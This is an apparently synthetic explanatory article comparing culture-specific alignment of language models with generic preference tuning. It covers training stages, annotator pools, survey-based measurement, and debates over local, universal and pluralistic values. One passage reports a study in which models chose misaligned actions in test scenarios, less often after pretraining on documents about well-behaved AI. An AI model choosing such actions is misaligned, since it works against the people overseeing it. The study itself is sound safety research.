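# Aligning AI models to the values of particular cultures, compared with generic preference tuning

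## What it means to align a model to a culture

Chatbots built on language models now advise people on matters where cultures differ, such as how to raise a child, how to mourn, and what one owes a parent. Cultural alignment tries to make that advice fit what the people of a particular culture or community consider right. Most developers instead tune their models on pooled judgments about which answers are more helpful, honest and safe. The people or AI systems that make those judgments don't represent any particular community.

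Suppose a woman in India asks a chatbot whether she should move her ageing father into a care home, and most people around her think a son or daughter should look after him at home. The model's answer depends on several stages of training, and a developer who wants a different answer can intervene at any of them.

### How a model gets its values

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of web pages, books and articles. It picks up attitudes as well as facts, since people fill their writing with praise and blame. The pretrained model can continue an essay defending filial duty or one opposing it. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training the model to imitate example answers so that it reliably answers questions. Next, in preference tuning, they train it on judgments about which of two or more answers is better.

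The older method of preference tuning first trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then trains the chatbot to score well with it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. In each step of direct preference optimization (DPO), the training program takes a question and two answers, one marked as preferred. For each answer, it computes how much more likely the model is to write it than a frozen copy from before preference tuning. It then adjusts the model to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The adjustment is large if the rejected answer has gained more in likelihood, and close to zero if the preferred answer has gained much more. At the first step the model and the copy are identical, so the adjustment has half its full strength.

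The preference-tuning step doesn't record why an answer won. Suppose a judge prefers a reply to the woman that starts with how her siblings could share the care over one that starts with a checklist for choosing a home. The model moves towards the first reply, and it would have done the same if the judge had only liked the shorter paragraphs.

### Whose judgments

A small group of people judged the outputs of early instruction-following models. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports using about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey about their background, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers acknowledged that this group did not represent everyone the models would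 affect, and raised the possibility of models that particular groups could tune or prompt to represent themselves.

Annotator pools have since grown. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, drew on more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. But a wide pool doesn't guarantee that the data will reflect cultural differences. Three to five people judged each pair of answers. The researchers kept the three judgments closest to each other and discarded the pair if even those three were far apart, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something. This is sensible for a question about Python code, but it is most likely to remove questions on which annotators from Manila and Milan might honestly disagree, such as one about moving a father into a care home.

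Often no person judges the answers. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 annotated UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a cheaper method for the family's reasoning model. For each of 200,000 prompts, the developers used a strong model's answer as the preferred one and a far smaller model's answer as the rejected one. The general chat version combines 125,000 such pairs with 125,000 that a GPT model judged, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

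Pairs like these are meant to improve capability, and hardly anyone would call them a statement of values, but values still get into training data. For example, Chinese models wrote many of the reasoning traces in Olmo 3's SFT data, and the developers filtered out traces with an excess of "Chinese political values". The filter is easy to defend, but it is still a choice between values in a pipeline that targets no culture.

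Generic preference tuning trains a model on pooled judgments about helpfulness, honesty and safety, without targeting any particular community. Culture-specific tuning is further training on questions, answers or judgments from one culture or community. In *CARE*, a clear example of culture-specific tuning, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, had nine models answer them, and asked native speakers to rate the answers from 1 to 10 for how well they met local expectations. The best-rated and worst-rated answers to each question form a pair for DPO, which is also used in generic tuning, so only the questions and judges differ. Only two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese speakers did the main rating. A second group re-rated a sample and agreed closely with the first. That agreement is reassuring for questions about proverbs and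 food, but less so for questions on which Arabs disagree among themselves.

### Where culture can enter

A developer can align a model to a culture through the pretraining text, the SFT examples, the preference pairs, the reward model or the prompt. These methods differ a good deal in cost and in how much they change the model's behavior.

The best evidence here that pretraining text has a lasting effect comes from research on AI misalignment. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on text with varying amounts of material about how AI systems behave. When synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs made up about 1% of the text, the models chose the misaligned action in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% without those documents. After identical SFT and DPO, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were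 9% and 34%. The researchers did not vary the text about families or religion, so the result is only suggestive for culture.

Reward models inherit leanings too, because developers build them on top of pretrained models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based one to "Freedom". The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data. One-word answers are very different from advice to a daughter, but a team that trains a reward model on Indian judgments should expect some of the base model's leaning to survive.

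Most of the change in a model's values after pretraining seems to come from SFT. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models took on 550 contested questions during training. On immigration, a Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, quickly turned neutral. The same model drifted towards support when trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, though neither dataset was designed to teach an opinion on immigration. Standard preference tuning after SFT changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. When the researchers built pairs that took opposite sides, DPO did shift the models' stances, but only partly if the new stance contradicted the one learned in SFT.

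A model can learn from a preference dataset only the differences that appear among the dataset's answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a Meta paper on pluralistic alignment, the wider effort to serve people whose values conflict. Their example is a user who is struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that speaks to their faith, and others want a secular one. If the model that drafts the candidate answers never writes the religious reply, no annotator can choose it, so recruiting annotators from a new country would not help. The researchers sampled sets of four answers to everyday prompts from 21 models, and on average only 15% of the sets contained even one answer that leaned towards traditional values.

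A model's earlier leanings are also harder to change with some training methods than with others. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans give different majority answers. They first trained copies of a model to lean towards one party or the other, to different degrees. A second round of SFT on a roughly half-and-half mix of answers brought every copy back to the middle. DPO on a balanced mix left the copies close to where they had started, and the strongly partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to shift. However, SFT also exaggerated whichever opinion held the majority in its data. American parties aren't cultures, but a team adapting a finished model to a new community faces the same choice between SFT and DPO.

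Cultural prompting takes the fewest resources of any way to align a model to a culture. A developer or user tells the model to answer as, or for, a member of a named culture. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the answer can draw only on what the model learned in earlier training. *From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a template that tells the model it is a chatbot of a given country and understands that country's cultural context.

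### Knowledge, norms and values

Studies of "culture" in language models measure at least three different things. Cultural knowledge consists of facts about a culture, such as its foods, festivals and gods. Social norms are expectations about behaviour, such as how to greet an elder. Values are people's priorities, such as placing duty to family above personal independence.

*Fluent but Foreign* (2025), which examines models for particular regions, tests knowledge with questions such as which god Hindus worship in the form of a monkey. It tests norms with short etiquette scenarios, where the model must decide whether the behaviour fits the local rules, and values with opinion surveys. Norms alone are difficult for models. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compares four frontier models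 with ratings of 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies and finds that the models severely underestimated how much societies differ.

Teaching a model more about a culture does not necessarily align it with that culture's values, because describing what a community believes and answering as its members would are separate behaviours, and training can change one without the other. A model may write an excellent essay on filial duty in India and then tell the woman to put her own wellbeing first. Zhang and colleagues identify the same problem in models, which know about a range of values but express only some of them by default. The two behaviours are also scored differently, because the monkey-god question has a right answer but the care-home question does not, and people on the same street may disagree about it.

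Four of the five categories in CARE (cultural entities, social norms, everyday commonsense, and literacy in proverbs and slang) concern knowledge or manners, and the fifth asks for subjective views of cultural items. A model that improves on CARE has learned something about China or Japan, but it may not rank duty and independence any differently. Gains from training on values can also be hard to interpret. Adilazuarda and colleagues tuned a base Llama model on survey answers about values and tested it on recognising offensive language in ten cultural settings. Its scores rose, but the share of unusable answers also fell from about 20% to 15%, so at least part of the gain probably came from following instructions better.

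In the illustration of the woman and her father, a generically tuned model would probably list considerations (his medical needs, the cost, her own health, what he wants) and leave the choice to her. That answer takes a position, though it sounds neutral, because it treats the decision as one for an individual to make. A culturally prompted model might speak of her father with more deference and mention joint families and what relatives may say, but give much the same list. Its knowledge and tone would have changed, but not its ranking. It might also overshoot and lecture her on duty because it associates duty with the word "India". A model tuned on the judgments of people like her neighbours might change the ranking itself, starting from the assumption that he stays with the family. It would ask which of the children can take him in and what help the family can hire, and bring up a care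 home only if all that fails.

### The measuring instruments

To tell whether such a move brings a model closer to a community, researchers need a record of what the community thinks. They usually use the World Values Survey (WVS), which polls people in some 120 countries on family, religion, trust and politics about every five years. In a typical item, respondents rate how important family is in their life on a scale from 1 to 4. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced the answers to two main dimensions. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular-rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy.

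The social psychologist Geert Hofstede proposed a different set, which *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) lists as power distance (roughly, how far people accept unequal power), uncertainty avoidance, individualism versus collectivism, masculinity versus femininity, and short-term versus long-term orientation. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz started from basic human values instead, and the refined version of his scheme has 19 of them. *The Culture Within* (2026) uses this scheme to connect norms with values, by having an AI model extract behavioural norms from country profiles and tag each norm with the Schwartz values behind it. In Schwartz's terms, the care-home question sets tradition and caring benevolence against self-direction in action.

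*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) points out that cultural dimensions correlate only partly in studies of people, so a model that matches Indians' views on religion may not match their views on old age. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) defines cultural alignment as reproducing a population's spread of opinion, and measures how well the share of people in favour correlates with the share of the model's answers in favour across topics. But the countries in that study already correlate with each other, mostly at between 0.7 and 0.95, so a model could score well for one country simply by resembling another.

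### Countries and languages as stand-ins

Most studies use country or language as a proxy for culture, because surveys group people by country and models group text by language. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, reviewed 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 and found that 36% used nationality as a proxy. Only 28% mentioned that their categories were too coarse to capture variation within a group. Language has a similar problem, since a label such as "Arabic" usually refers to a prestigious standard variety. Adilazuarda and colleagues use Iraq and Jordan to represent Arab culture in their experiments, and Argentina and Mexico to represent Spanish-speaking culture, but acknowledge that this leaves out subcultures, ethnicity and religion.

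The loss is large even on the broadest measures. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers that leaned towards opposite poles of the Inglehart and Welzel dimensions. In every country most people clustered near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations of traditional or secular values with survival or self-expression values. The woman in the example could belong to any of these groups. She might be a Tamil Christian, or a lawyer in Mumbai whose friends have all used care homes, or she may disagree with her neighbours, which could be why she is asking a chatbot.

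## The arguments for local, universal and adaptable values

If the woman in the care-home example disagrees with her neighbours, a developer who wants to align a chatbot to "her culture" has to decide whose view counts. Advocates of local values would let her community set the standard, because they think a value has a definite meaning only in particular situations. Universalists would hold every model to one standard, such as human rights, partly to protect people like her from the majority around them. Other researchers want a single model that can adapt to many sets of values. These camps disagree about both ethics and how people and models behave, and experiments can help resolve only the disagreements about behaviour.

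### The case for local values

One version of the local argument comes from feminist epistemology, which studies how gender and social position shape what people know. In *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) extend the idea to values, arguing that people who share a value can still differ over it in three ways. They may interpret it differently. A follower of the philosopher John Rawls calls a distribution fair if it does the most for the worst-off, while an Aristotelian wants like cases treated alike. They may also need different means to live up to it. A lender who cares about the worst-off should worry most about approving loans that people can't repay, and a hospital about missed diagnoses. They may also rank the value differently against others, such as free speech against protection from hate speech.

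The same is true of respect for one's parents. One family thinks it means looking after a father at home, while another thinks it means letting him choose. Two families who agree on the meaning may still need different arrangements, depending on whether a sibling lives nearby. A rule to "respect the elderly" therefore gives a model very little guidance about what a particular family should do.

Arzberger and colleagues similarly object that preference tuning ignores the circumstances in which a rater chose. In their example, a rater under acute stress prefers an empathetic reply to a practical one, and the model learns to favour empathy with everybody. They note that raters in several well-known projects agreed only 63% to 77% of the time, and they expect agreement to fall as the pool of raters becomes more diverse. They therefore propose collecting information about raters' situations and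 continuing to gather feedback from real users after release.

This shows that someone has to interpret "respect", but not that it should be the community rather than the woman herself. Arzberger and colleagues leave the question open. They consider both personalising a model to each user, which could trap people in echo chambers, and looking for principles that different groups share. They also say that situated values still need a normative basis, and their example is act utilitarianism (do whatever produces the most happiness), which is a universal moral theory.

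In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, offer a better reason to put communities in charge. They see norms as a social technology that allows people to live together without agreeing on fundamentals. A norm exists where people habitually approve of some behaviour or disapprove of its opposite. The researchers borrow the philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between "thin" principles that many cultures share and the "thick" morality of a particular culture. People feel violations of both equally strongly, and they can't easily tell which of their own rules outsiders would accept. A developer who builds only on the shared principles will get a model that pleases nobody because it tries to please everyone. Leibo and colleagues think many chatbots already have this problem,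 because they talk like corporate customer service.

They propose a tree of models instead. A provider trains a base model and remains responsible for the fundamental safety, ethical and legal safeguards. Communities and app developers copy the base model and adapt their copies with written instructions, further training or extra tools. A comedy-writing app for a religiously conservative country would apply a different standard for acceptable jokes than one for a secular country. Community members would continue to teach their model by praising or scolding it, or by letting it learn from how they praise and scold each other.

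In a later paper, *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue against what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people would agree on a single ethics under ideal conditions. They compare rejecting it to rejecting Euclid's parallel postulate, which gives a different but consistent geometry. They also cite as evidence disagreements that persist despite more education, information and time to think. These two arguments are hard to combine, because evidence can't count against an axiom that people are free to adopt or reject. If convergence is instead a factual claim about ideal conditions, disagreement under ordinary conditions is only weak evidence against it. Their practical argument seems stronger to me. They point out that developers are building models now for people who disagree now, and they predict that a one-size-fits-all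 model may provoke resistance and erode trust, though this prediction could turn out to be false.

In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) add an argument about power. They argue that developers always align a model to somebody, and that calling the result universal hides whom they chose. They quote OpenAI's 2022 admission that no system can be "aligned to everyone's preferences at once". Consulting the public may not change much. Researchers asked about 1,000 Americans for input on principles for Anthropic's models, but according to Peter and Devlin, the company adopted only one of the principles the public had voted for.

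*CALMA* (Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a process for finding out which criteria a community wants a model to meet. Participants name the criteria themselves, instead of rating answers for "helpfulness" or "harmlessness". They first learn what the model is for and practise on an unrelated topic, so that the researchers don't suggest values to them. They then chat freely with the model, label the values they notice in its replies, and sort the labels into groups. Finally, they meet to agree on the criteria that matter most.

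The researchers asked MIT students and professionals from India to label replies from a chatbot that teaches history. One reply described Thanksgiving as a harvest feast that the Pilgrims shared with the Wampanoag. The MIT students' labels ranged from "factual" and "dry" to "racially biased" and "American viewpoint". Both groups complained of "bias", but the Indian group stressed religious and colonial bias, while the MIT group stressed slavery, Indigenous narratives and cultural framing. Pooling the two sets of labels would combine these different concerns into a single complaint.

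The pilot is suggestive at best. Neither group was representative, and the groups differed in occupation as well as country, so culture may not explain the contrast. Early participants also produced labels like "summary" and "conclusion" until the researchers improved the participants' training. This fits the argument in *Empowering Community-Driven Determination of Values for Language Models* (Raman, 2024) that people who don't know the technology can contribute less to such exercises. Most importantly, nobody trained a model on the results, so it is unknown whether the participants would have preferred that model.

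### The case for a universal standard

Advocates of local values acknowledge that communities have approved of terrible things. Leibo and colleagues (2024) note that people once considered slavery appropriate, and they cite research showing that women volunteer for necessary but unrewarding tasks more often than men do, and more often agree when asked. If daughters and daughters-in-law do most of the caring in the woman's community, a chatbot that learned from her neighbours would advise her to do the same, as they expect. A universalist would reply that her claim to a life of her own doesn't depend on how many neighbours recognise it.

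An advocate of local values could answer that she is free to use another chatbot. Leibo and colleagues discuss this possibility using the economist Charles Tiebout's model, in which people move to the community whose services suit them and communities improve as they compete. But they admit that the model may fail where people have close ties to their community, because they would lose too much by leaving. A woman who depends on her family for money or housing is in that position, and she may also badly need an outside standard.

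The most ambitious universal proposal is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" of 2004. Leibo and colleagues, who reject it, quote its definition as what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and "had grown up farther together". In a thought experiment of his that they retell, religious fundamentalists are about to finish the first superintelligent AI when they stop to imagine an atheist building it instead. Neither side would want the other's beliefs imposed on it, and both eventually accept that neither should build its own beliefs into the AI. The story is a decent argument for a rule against imposing one's values on others, but it gives little help with the question of where an old man should live.

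A universalist also does not need convergence. Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, which Arzberger and colleagues discuss, requires only that people accept the same principles, each for their own reasons. A Hindu priest, a Christian nurse and a secular lawyer could all oppose locking an old man in an institution against his will, even if they disagreed about why it is wrong.

Arzberger and colleagues report that critics have called human rights a Western idea that other cultures may find hard to adopt. But a principle's origin doesn't determine whether it protects people, and the objection is weaker when people within the culture appeal to the principle themselves. The more serious problem is that a universal standard rules out some bad answers but leaves most of the advice open. For example, a father can live at home or in a care home without anyone violating his rights or his daughter's.

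The local and universal positions differ less in practice than in rhetoric. Leibo and colleagues leave basic safeguards with the provider of the base model, and in their 2025 paper they write that accepting diversity doesn't mean "anything goes", citing the widespread condemnation of war crimes. They regard such limits as the product of history and politics, whereas many universalists would call them moral truths, but a model could follow the same rule either way. The two sides still disagree about how many limits should apply everywhere. The 2024 paper discusses whether a provider should stop an extremist social network from telling its chatbot to deny the Holocaust, and concludes that no single answer fits all questions of this kind, whereas a universalist would want the answer settled in advance.

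### The case for adaptable models

A single model might be able to serve people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of this ability.

- **Overton pluralism:** for a question x, the model presents every reasonable answer. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public finds acceptable. The model would tell the woman about family care, a paid nurse and a care home, with the reasons people give for each.
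- **Steerable pluralism:** the model takes a question x and an attribute a, such as a culture, a philosophy or a single value, and gives an answer that faithfully reflects a. The woman could ask what a traditional Tamil family would advise.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60% of that population would keep the father at home, the model recommends this in 60% of conversations.

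The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places most work on cultural alignment under steerable pluralism. Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey, but it is a strange way to give advice, since the answer the woman received would depend on chance. Sorensen and colleagues accept that one model may not be able to satisfy all three definitions.

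Supporters of adaptable values mainly argue that tuning to an average preference treats disagreement as noise, when it is information about what people want. If developers tune a model so firmly to one outlook that nobody can steer it away, it is of little use to people with a different outlook. They also argue that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, and that many societies value pluralism for its own sake.

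But with an adaptable model, someone still has to make contested decisions about which answers are reasonable, which attributes users may select, or which population to copy. Sorensen and colleagues warn that such models can give false balance to strong and weak views, stereotype people when an attribute is too broad, and repeat harmful opinions because they are popular. They want customisation to stay within bounds, so they too need a shared minimum standard.

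It's also hard to tell whether a model has really adopted a perspective. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of decisions in organisations, scored models on both their decisions and the process behind them. In one domain, models with very different process scores were about equally accurate. A chatbot could likewise recommend family care because it weighs duty as the woman's community does, or because it links the word "India" with large households. The difference would matter if she mentioned something unusual, such as a father who used to beat her.

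Local and adaptable designs can also be combined. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, had a base model consult several community-specific models and another model merge their views into one answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give several perspectives directly. Leibo and colleagues doubt this is the right goal. They argue that if people can choose among many AIs, it matters much less whether any one of them represents everybody, and more whether people accept the authority of those who set its norms.

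### What preference tuning does to a split population

Generic preference tuning has its own way of handling disagreement, although developers rarely choose it deliberately. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer answer A, in which the father stays with his family, and 40% prefer answer B, a care home. Developers usually fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the rewards r(A) and r(B) into a probability that A wins:

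P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

For this to equal 0.6, e^(r(A) − r(B)) must equal 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The reward gap is therefore ln(1.5), about 0.405. No information has been lost so far, because anyone who knows the gap can calculate the 60–40 split.

The loss comes in the next step. The developer tunes the chatbot to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. In the standard version, the penalty is a weight β multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the odds of A against B become

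e^(0.405/0.1) = 1.5^10 ≈ 58 to 1.

The tuned model gives answer A about 98% of the time. With the same β, a 55–45 split among raters becomes roughly 88–12, and a 51–49 split becomes 60–40. A β of 1 would have preserved the original 60–40 split, so the size of the effect depends on a setting that raters never see. DPO has the same optimum, since it derives from the same objective. The 98% figure is an illustration rather than a forecast, because real training stops short of the optimum and real models choose among far more than two answers. Experiments have found that tuning reduces variety, though by differing amounts.

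Separate models for separate communities help some people and hurt others. Universalists worry that local tuning almost always produces the answer the local majority prefers, even when many people in the community disagree. Suppose two communities are the same size, and 90% of people in one prefer answer A but only 30% in the other do, so 60% prefer it overall. A model tuned on the pooled preferences gives everyone A about 98% of the time, and people get the answer they prefer in about 60% of conversations. Using a separate model for each community raises that to 80%, but the 30% in the second community who prefer A then get it only about once in 4,800 conversations.

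The result can be stranger with more than two answers. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's culture, income or mood. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer.

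For example, suppose there is a third answer, a paid nurse at home, and 60% of raters rank family care first, the nurse second and the care home last. The other 40% rank the nurse first, the care home second and family care last. Family care beats each alternative 60% of the time, so it averages 60%. The nurse beats family care only 40% of the time but always beats the care home, so it averages 70%. The nurse wins, even though a majority prefers family care to either alternative. Without the care home among the candidate answers, family care would have won.

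The majority could also cheat by falsely ranking the nurse below the care home, which would lower the nurse's average to 40% and make family care win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count is known to reward such misreporting. A community that knows its ratings will shape a model has the same incentive, which is a problem for proposals to let communities train their own models.

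Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In an example from the same paper, a chatbot advises American students on applying to college, and most of its users come from wealthier families. These users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Suppose that 80% of users are wealthier and each lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grants, while the other 20% each gain 10 points. Mentioning the grants benefits the average user by 1.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving them out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. They add that giving extra weight to intense preferences could also be dangerous, since fanatics have intense preferences.

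One proposed reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, the visible text explained 53% of the variation in scores on a dataset that mixed judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone. A developer could use this method to detect that raters are applying different standards to a question, even when nobody has recorded who the raters are, but not to decide which standard to use.

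Sorensen and colleagues would make that choice explicit. They suggest modelling each member of a "jury" separately and combining their scores with a formula that has an adjustable parameter. At zero, the formula takes the plain average. As the parameter rises, it gives more weight to the people an answer serves worst, and in the limit only the worst-off person counts. Developers could use this rule within one culture or across all of them, but would have to defend their choice of parameter on moral grounds.

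### When a community needs its own data

Even if communities should have their own standards, a small set of local ratings may estimate those standards badly. Suppose ten communities provide 25 ratings each, and individual ratings vary around their community's average with a variance of 1. An estimate from one community's own ratings has an expected squared error of 1/25, or 0.04. Pooling all 250 ratings reduces the sampling error to 1/250, or 0.004, but the pooled estimate measures the average across all communities. If one community's true average differs from the overall average by d, the pooled estimate's total error for that community is 0.004 + d².

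Splitting the data therefore works better than pooling it when d² is greater than 0.036, or when the distance is above about 0.19, roughly a fifth of the typical spread between individuals. The threshold distance falls to 0.06 with 250 ratings per community and rises to 0.42 with only five. A small dataset can justify separate tuning on questions where communities differ sharply, while pooling works better on the rest.

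The calculation assumes that ratings are independent, that communities are equally large and equally varied, and that each person's community is labelled correctly. It also assumes that the community's average is the right target, which a universalist or a dissenting member would dispute. A developer can also combine the two estimates. At the threshold, where each has an error of 0.04, their simple average has an error of 0.022. This favours designs like the tree of models, in which a community adjusts a shared base instead of starting from nothing.

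### Which disputes evidence can settle

A survey can show how many Indians think a daughter should take her father in, but not whether she should. Evidence also can't determine how much authority a majority should have over members who disagree, whether a great benefit to a few outweighs a small harm to many, or what belongs in the common floor. Researchers can't test whether people's views would converge under ideal conditions, but they can test weaker versions of this claim, such as whether views move closer together after people deliberate.

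Other parts of the dispute can be tested by experiment. Researchers can measure whether communities differ enough to justify separate data, and on which questions. They can ask members of a community to compare a local model with a generic one without knowing which is which. Soni and colleagues suggest such a test for models trained on criteria that participants name. The same method would show whether one steerable model can match several separately tuned ones, and researchers could interview members to learn whether they recognise the reasons the steerable model gives or find them stereotyped. Researchers can also question a model about human rights before and after local tuning, to see whether it still meets the common minimum standard.

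If people in a community can't tell a local model from a generic one, or don't prefer it, the local position loses much of its practical appeal, however good the philosophical argument for it. If they strongly prefer the local model and it still respects the floor, a universalist has little reason to object. The hardest result to interpret would be a model that most of the community loves but the woman in the example finds unbearable.

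## Surveys given to models: their default values and the effect of prompts

Before tuning a model to a culture, a developer needs to know how much the model's values already differ from that culture's, and whether adding a sentence to the prompt would remove the difference without tuning. Researchers usually test this by giving the model a questionnaire that people in many countries have already answered. On most of these tests, models' answers are closest to those of people in a few rich, mostly Western countries. Telling a model which country to answer for usually brings its answers closer to that country's, but it makes the match worse for some countries and leaves it poor for others.

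### How the comparison works

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) used a simple version of the method in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They gave five GPT models the ten survey questions behind Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions, such as whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. They told the models to answer as "an average human being", varied the wording, and averaged the answers. They then placed each model on a map of 107 countries and territories, with the two dimensions as axes. The cultural distance between a model and a country is the straight-line distance between their points.

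A single point hides disagreement within a country. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, therefore compared whole spreads of opinion on 144 WVS questions in 66 countries. They had eight models state their answers as percentages, such as 31% for the first option and 4% for the second. For a question with N options, the cultural alignment score is

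1 − WD / (N − 1)

where WD, the Wasserstein distance, is how many steps along the scale the average answer has to move to turn one spread into the other. Suppose 80% of a country's people call family "very important" and 20% "rather important", while the model splits evenly between the two. Moving 30% of the answers by one step makes the spreads match, so WD is 0.3, and on a four-point scale the score is 0.9. A score that looks excellent can hide a sizeable disagreement, and gaps of a few hundredths between countries are worth taking seriously.

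Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, used correlations instead. They gave ten models 63 items from the WVS and Hofstede's Values Survey Module in 11 languages, and collected 332,640 answers. One correlation measures, for a single question, whether the model's answers rise and fall from country to country as people's answers do. The other measures, for a single country, whether the model gives high ratings to the same things as its people. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, which matters for the debate about prompts.

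All three methods assume that a model's survey answers say something about how it behaves elsewhere, which is far from certain.

### Where models stand by default

When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan on Tao and colleagues' map. All five GPT models leaned strongly towards self-expression values, such as tolerance of foreigners and of different sexual orientations. They varied more on religion and tradition, with no clear trend from older to newer models.

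Liu and colleagues found a similar ranking with many more questions. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but only 0.786 for Egypt and 0.788 for Myanmar. On a four-point question, the gap between the United States and Egypt is about as large as moving a third of all answers by one step. GPT-5 had the best average across countries, at 0.862. The average of human opinion around the world matched most countries better than DeepSeek-R1 did, so the need to serve everyone at once doesn't fully explain the model's failure.

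The answers of the ten models that Rigouts Terryn and Bulté tested leaned towards those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The models were fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on some, especially social tolerance. For example, when asked in the surveyed countries' languages how justifiable homosexuality is, they nearly always gave a high rating, whereas people's answers differ widely between countries. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was therefore only 0.10 for the models, compared with 0.59 across the countries' average answers.

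The choice of questionnaire affects which country a model is closest to, though. On Tao and colleagues' map, GPT-4 was closest to Australia, Iceland and New Zealand. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave GPT-4 Hofstede's 24 questions, many of them about work, and found that it was closest to Iran out of six countries. They also tested models from 2025, and five of the eight models they tested were closest to the United States.

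#### Chinese and American models

Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* that models' default values reflect the country that built them. They took statements from the debating website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned", and scored how strongly agreement with each one indicates a high or low position on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. They then asked GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 in English, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 in Chinese, whether they agreed with 281 such statements. The American models generally agreed that unpaid internships should be banned and the Chinese models generally disagreed, which the researchers interpreted as greater acceptance of hierarchy in the Chinese models. The two groups of models differed in the same direction as Americans and Chinese people on all six dimensions.

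That headline comparison uses only the statements on which the two groups of models disagreed, and it stretches the results to fit a scale from 0 to 100. Selecting for disagreement guarantees a visible gap but not its direction, so the match on six dimensions is still mild evidence. But when the researchers used all the statements, DeepSeek-R1 looked much like the American models on hierarchy and scored highest of the four on indulgence. Only Qwen fitted the Chinese profile throughout. With two models per country, the comparison can't separate the effect of a model's country from the effect of its developer's training data. The scores for the statements also came from the four models. Human annotators checked a sample of these scores and mostly agreed with them, but the annotators had American and European backgrounds.

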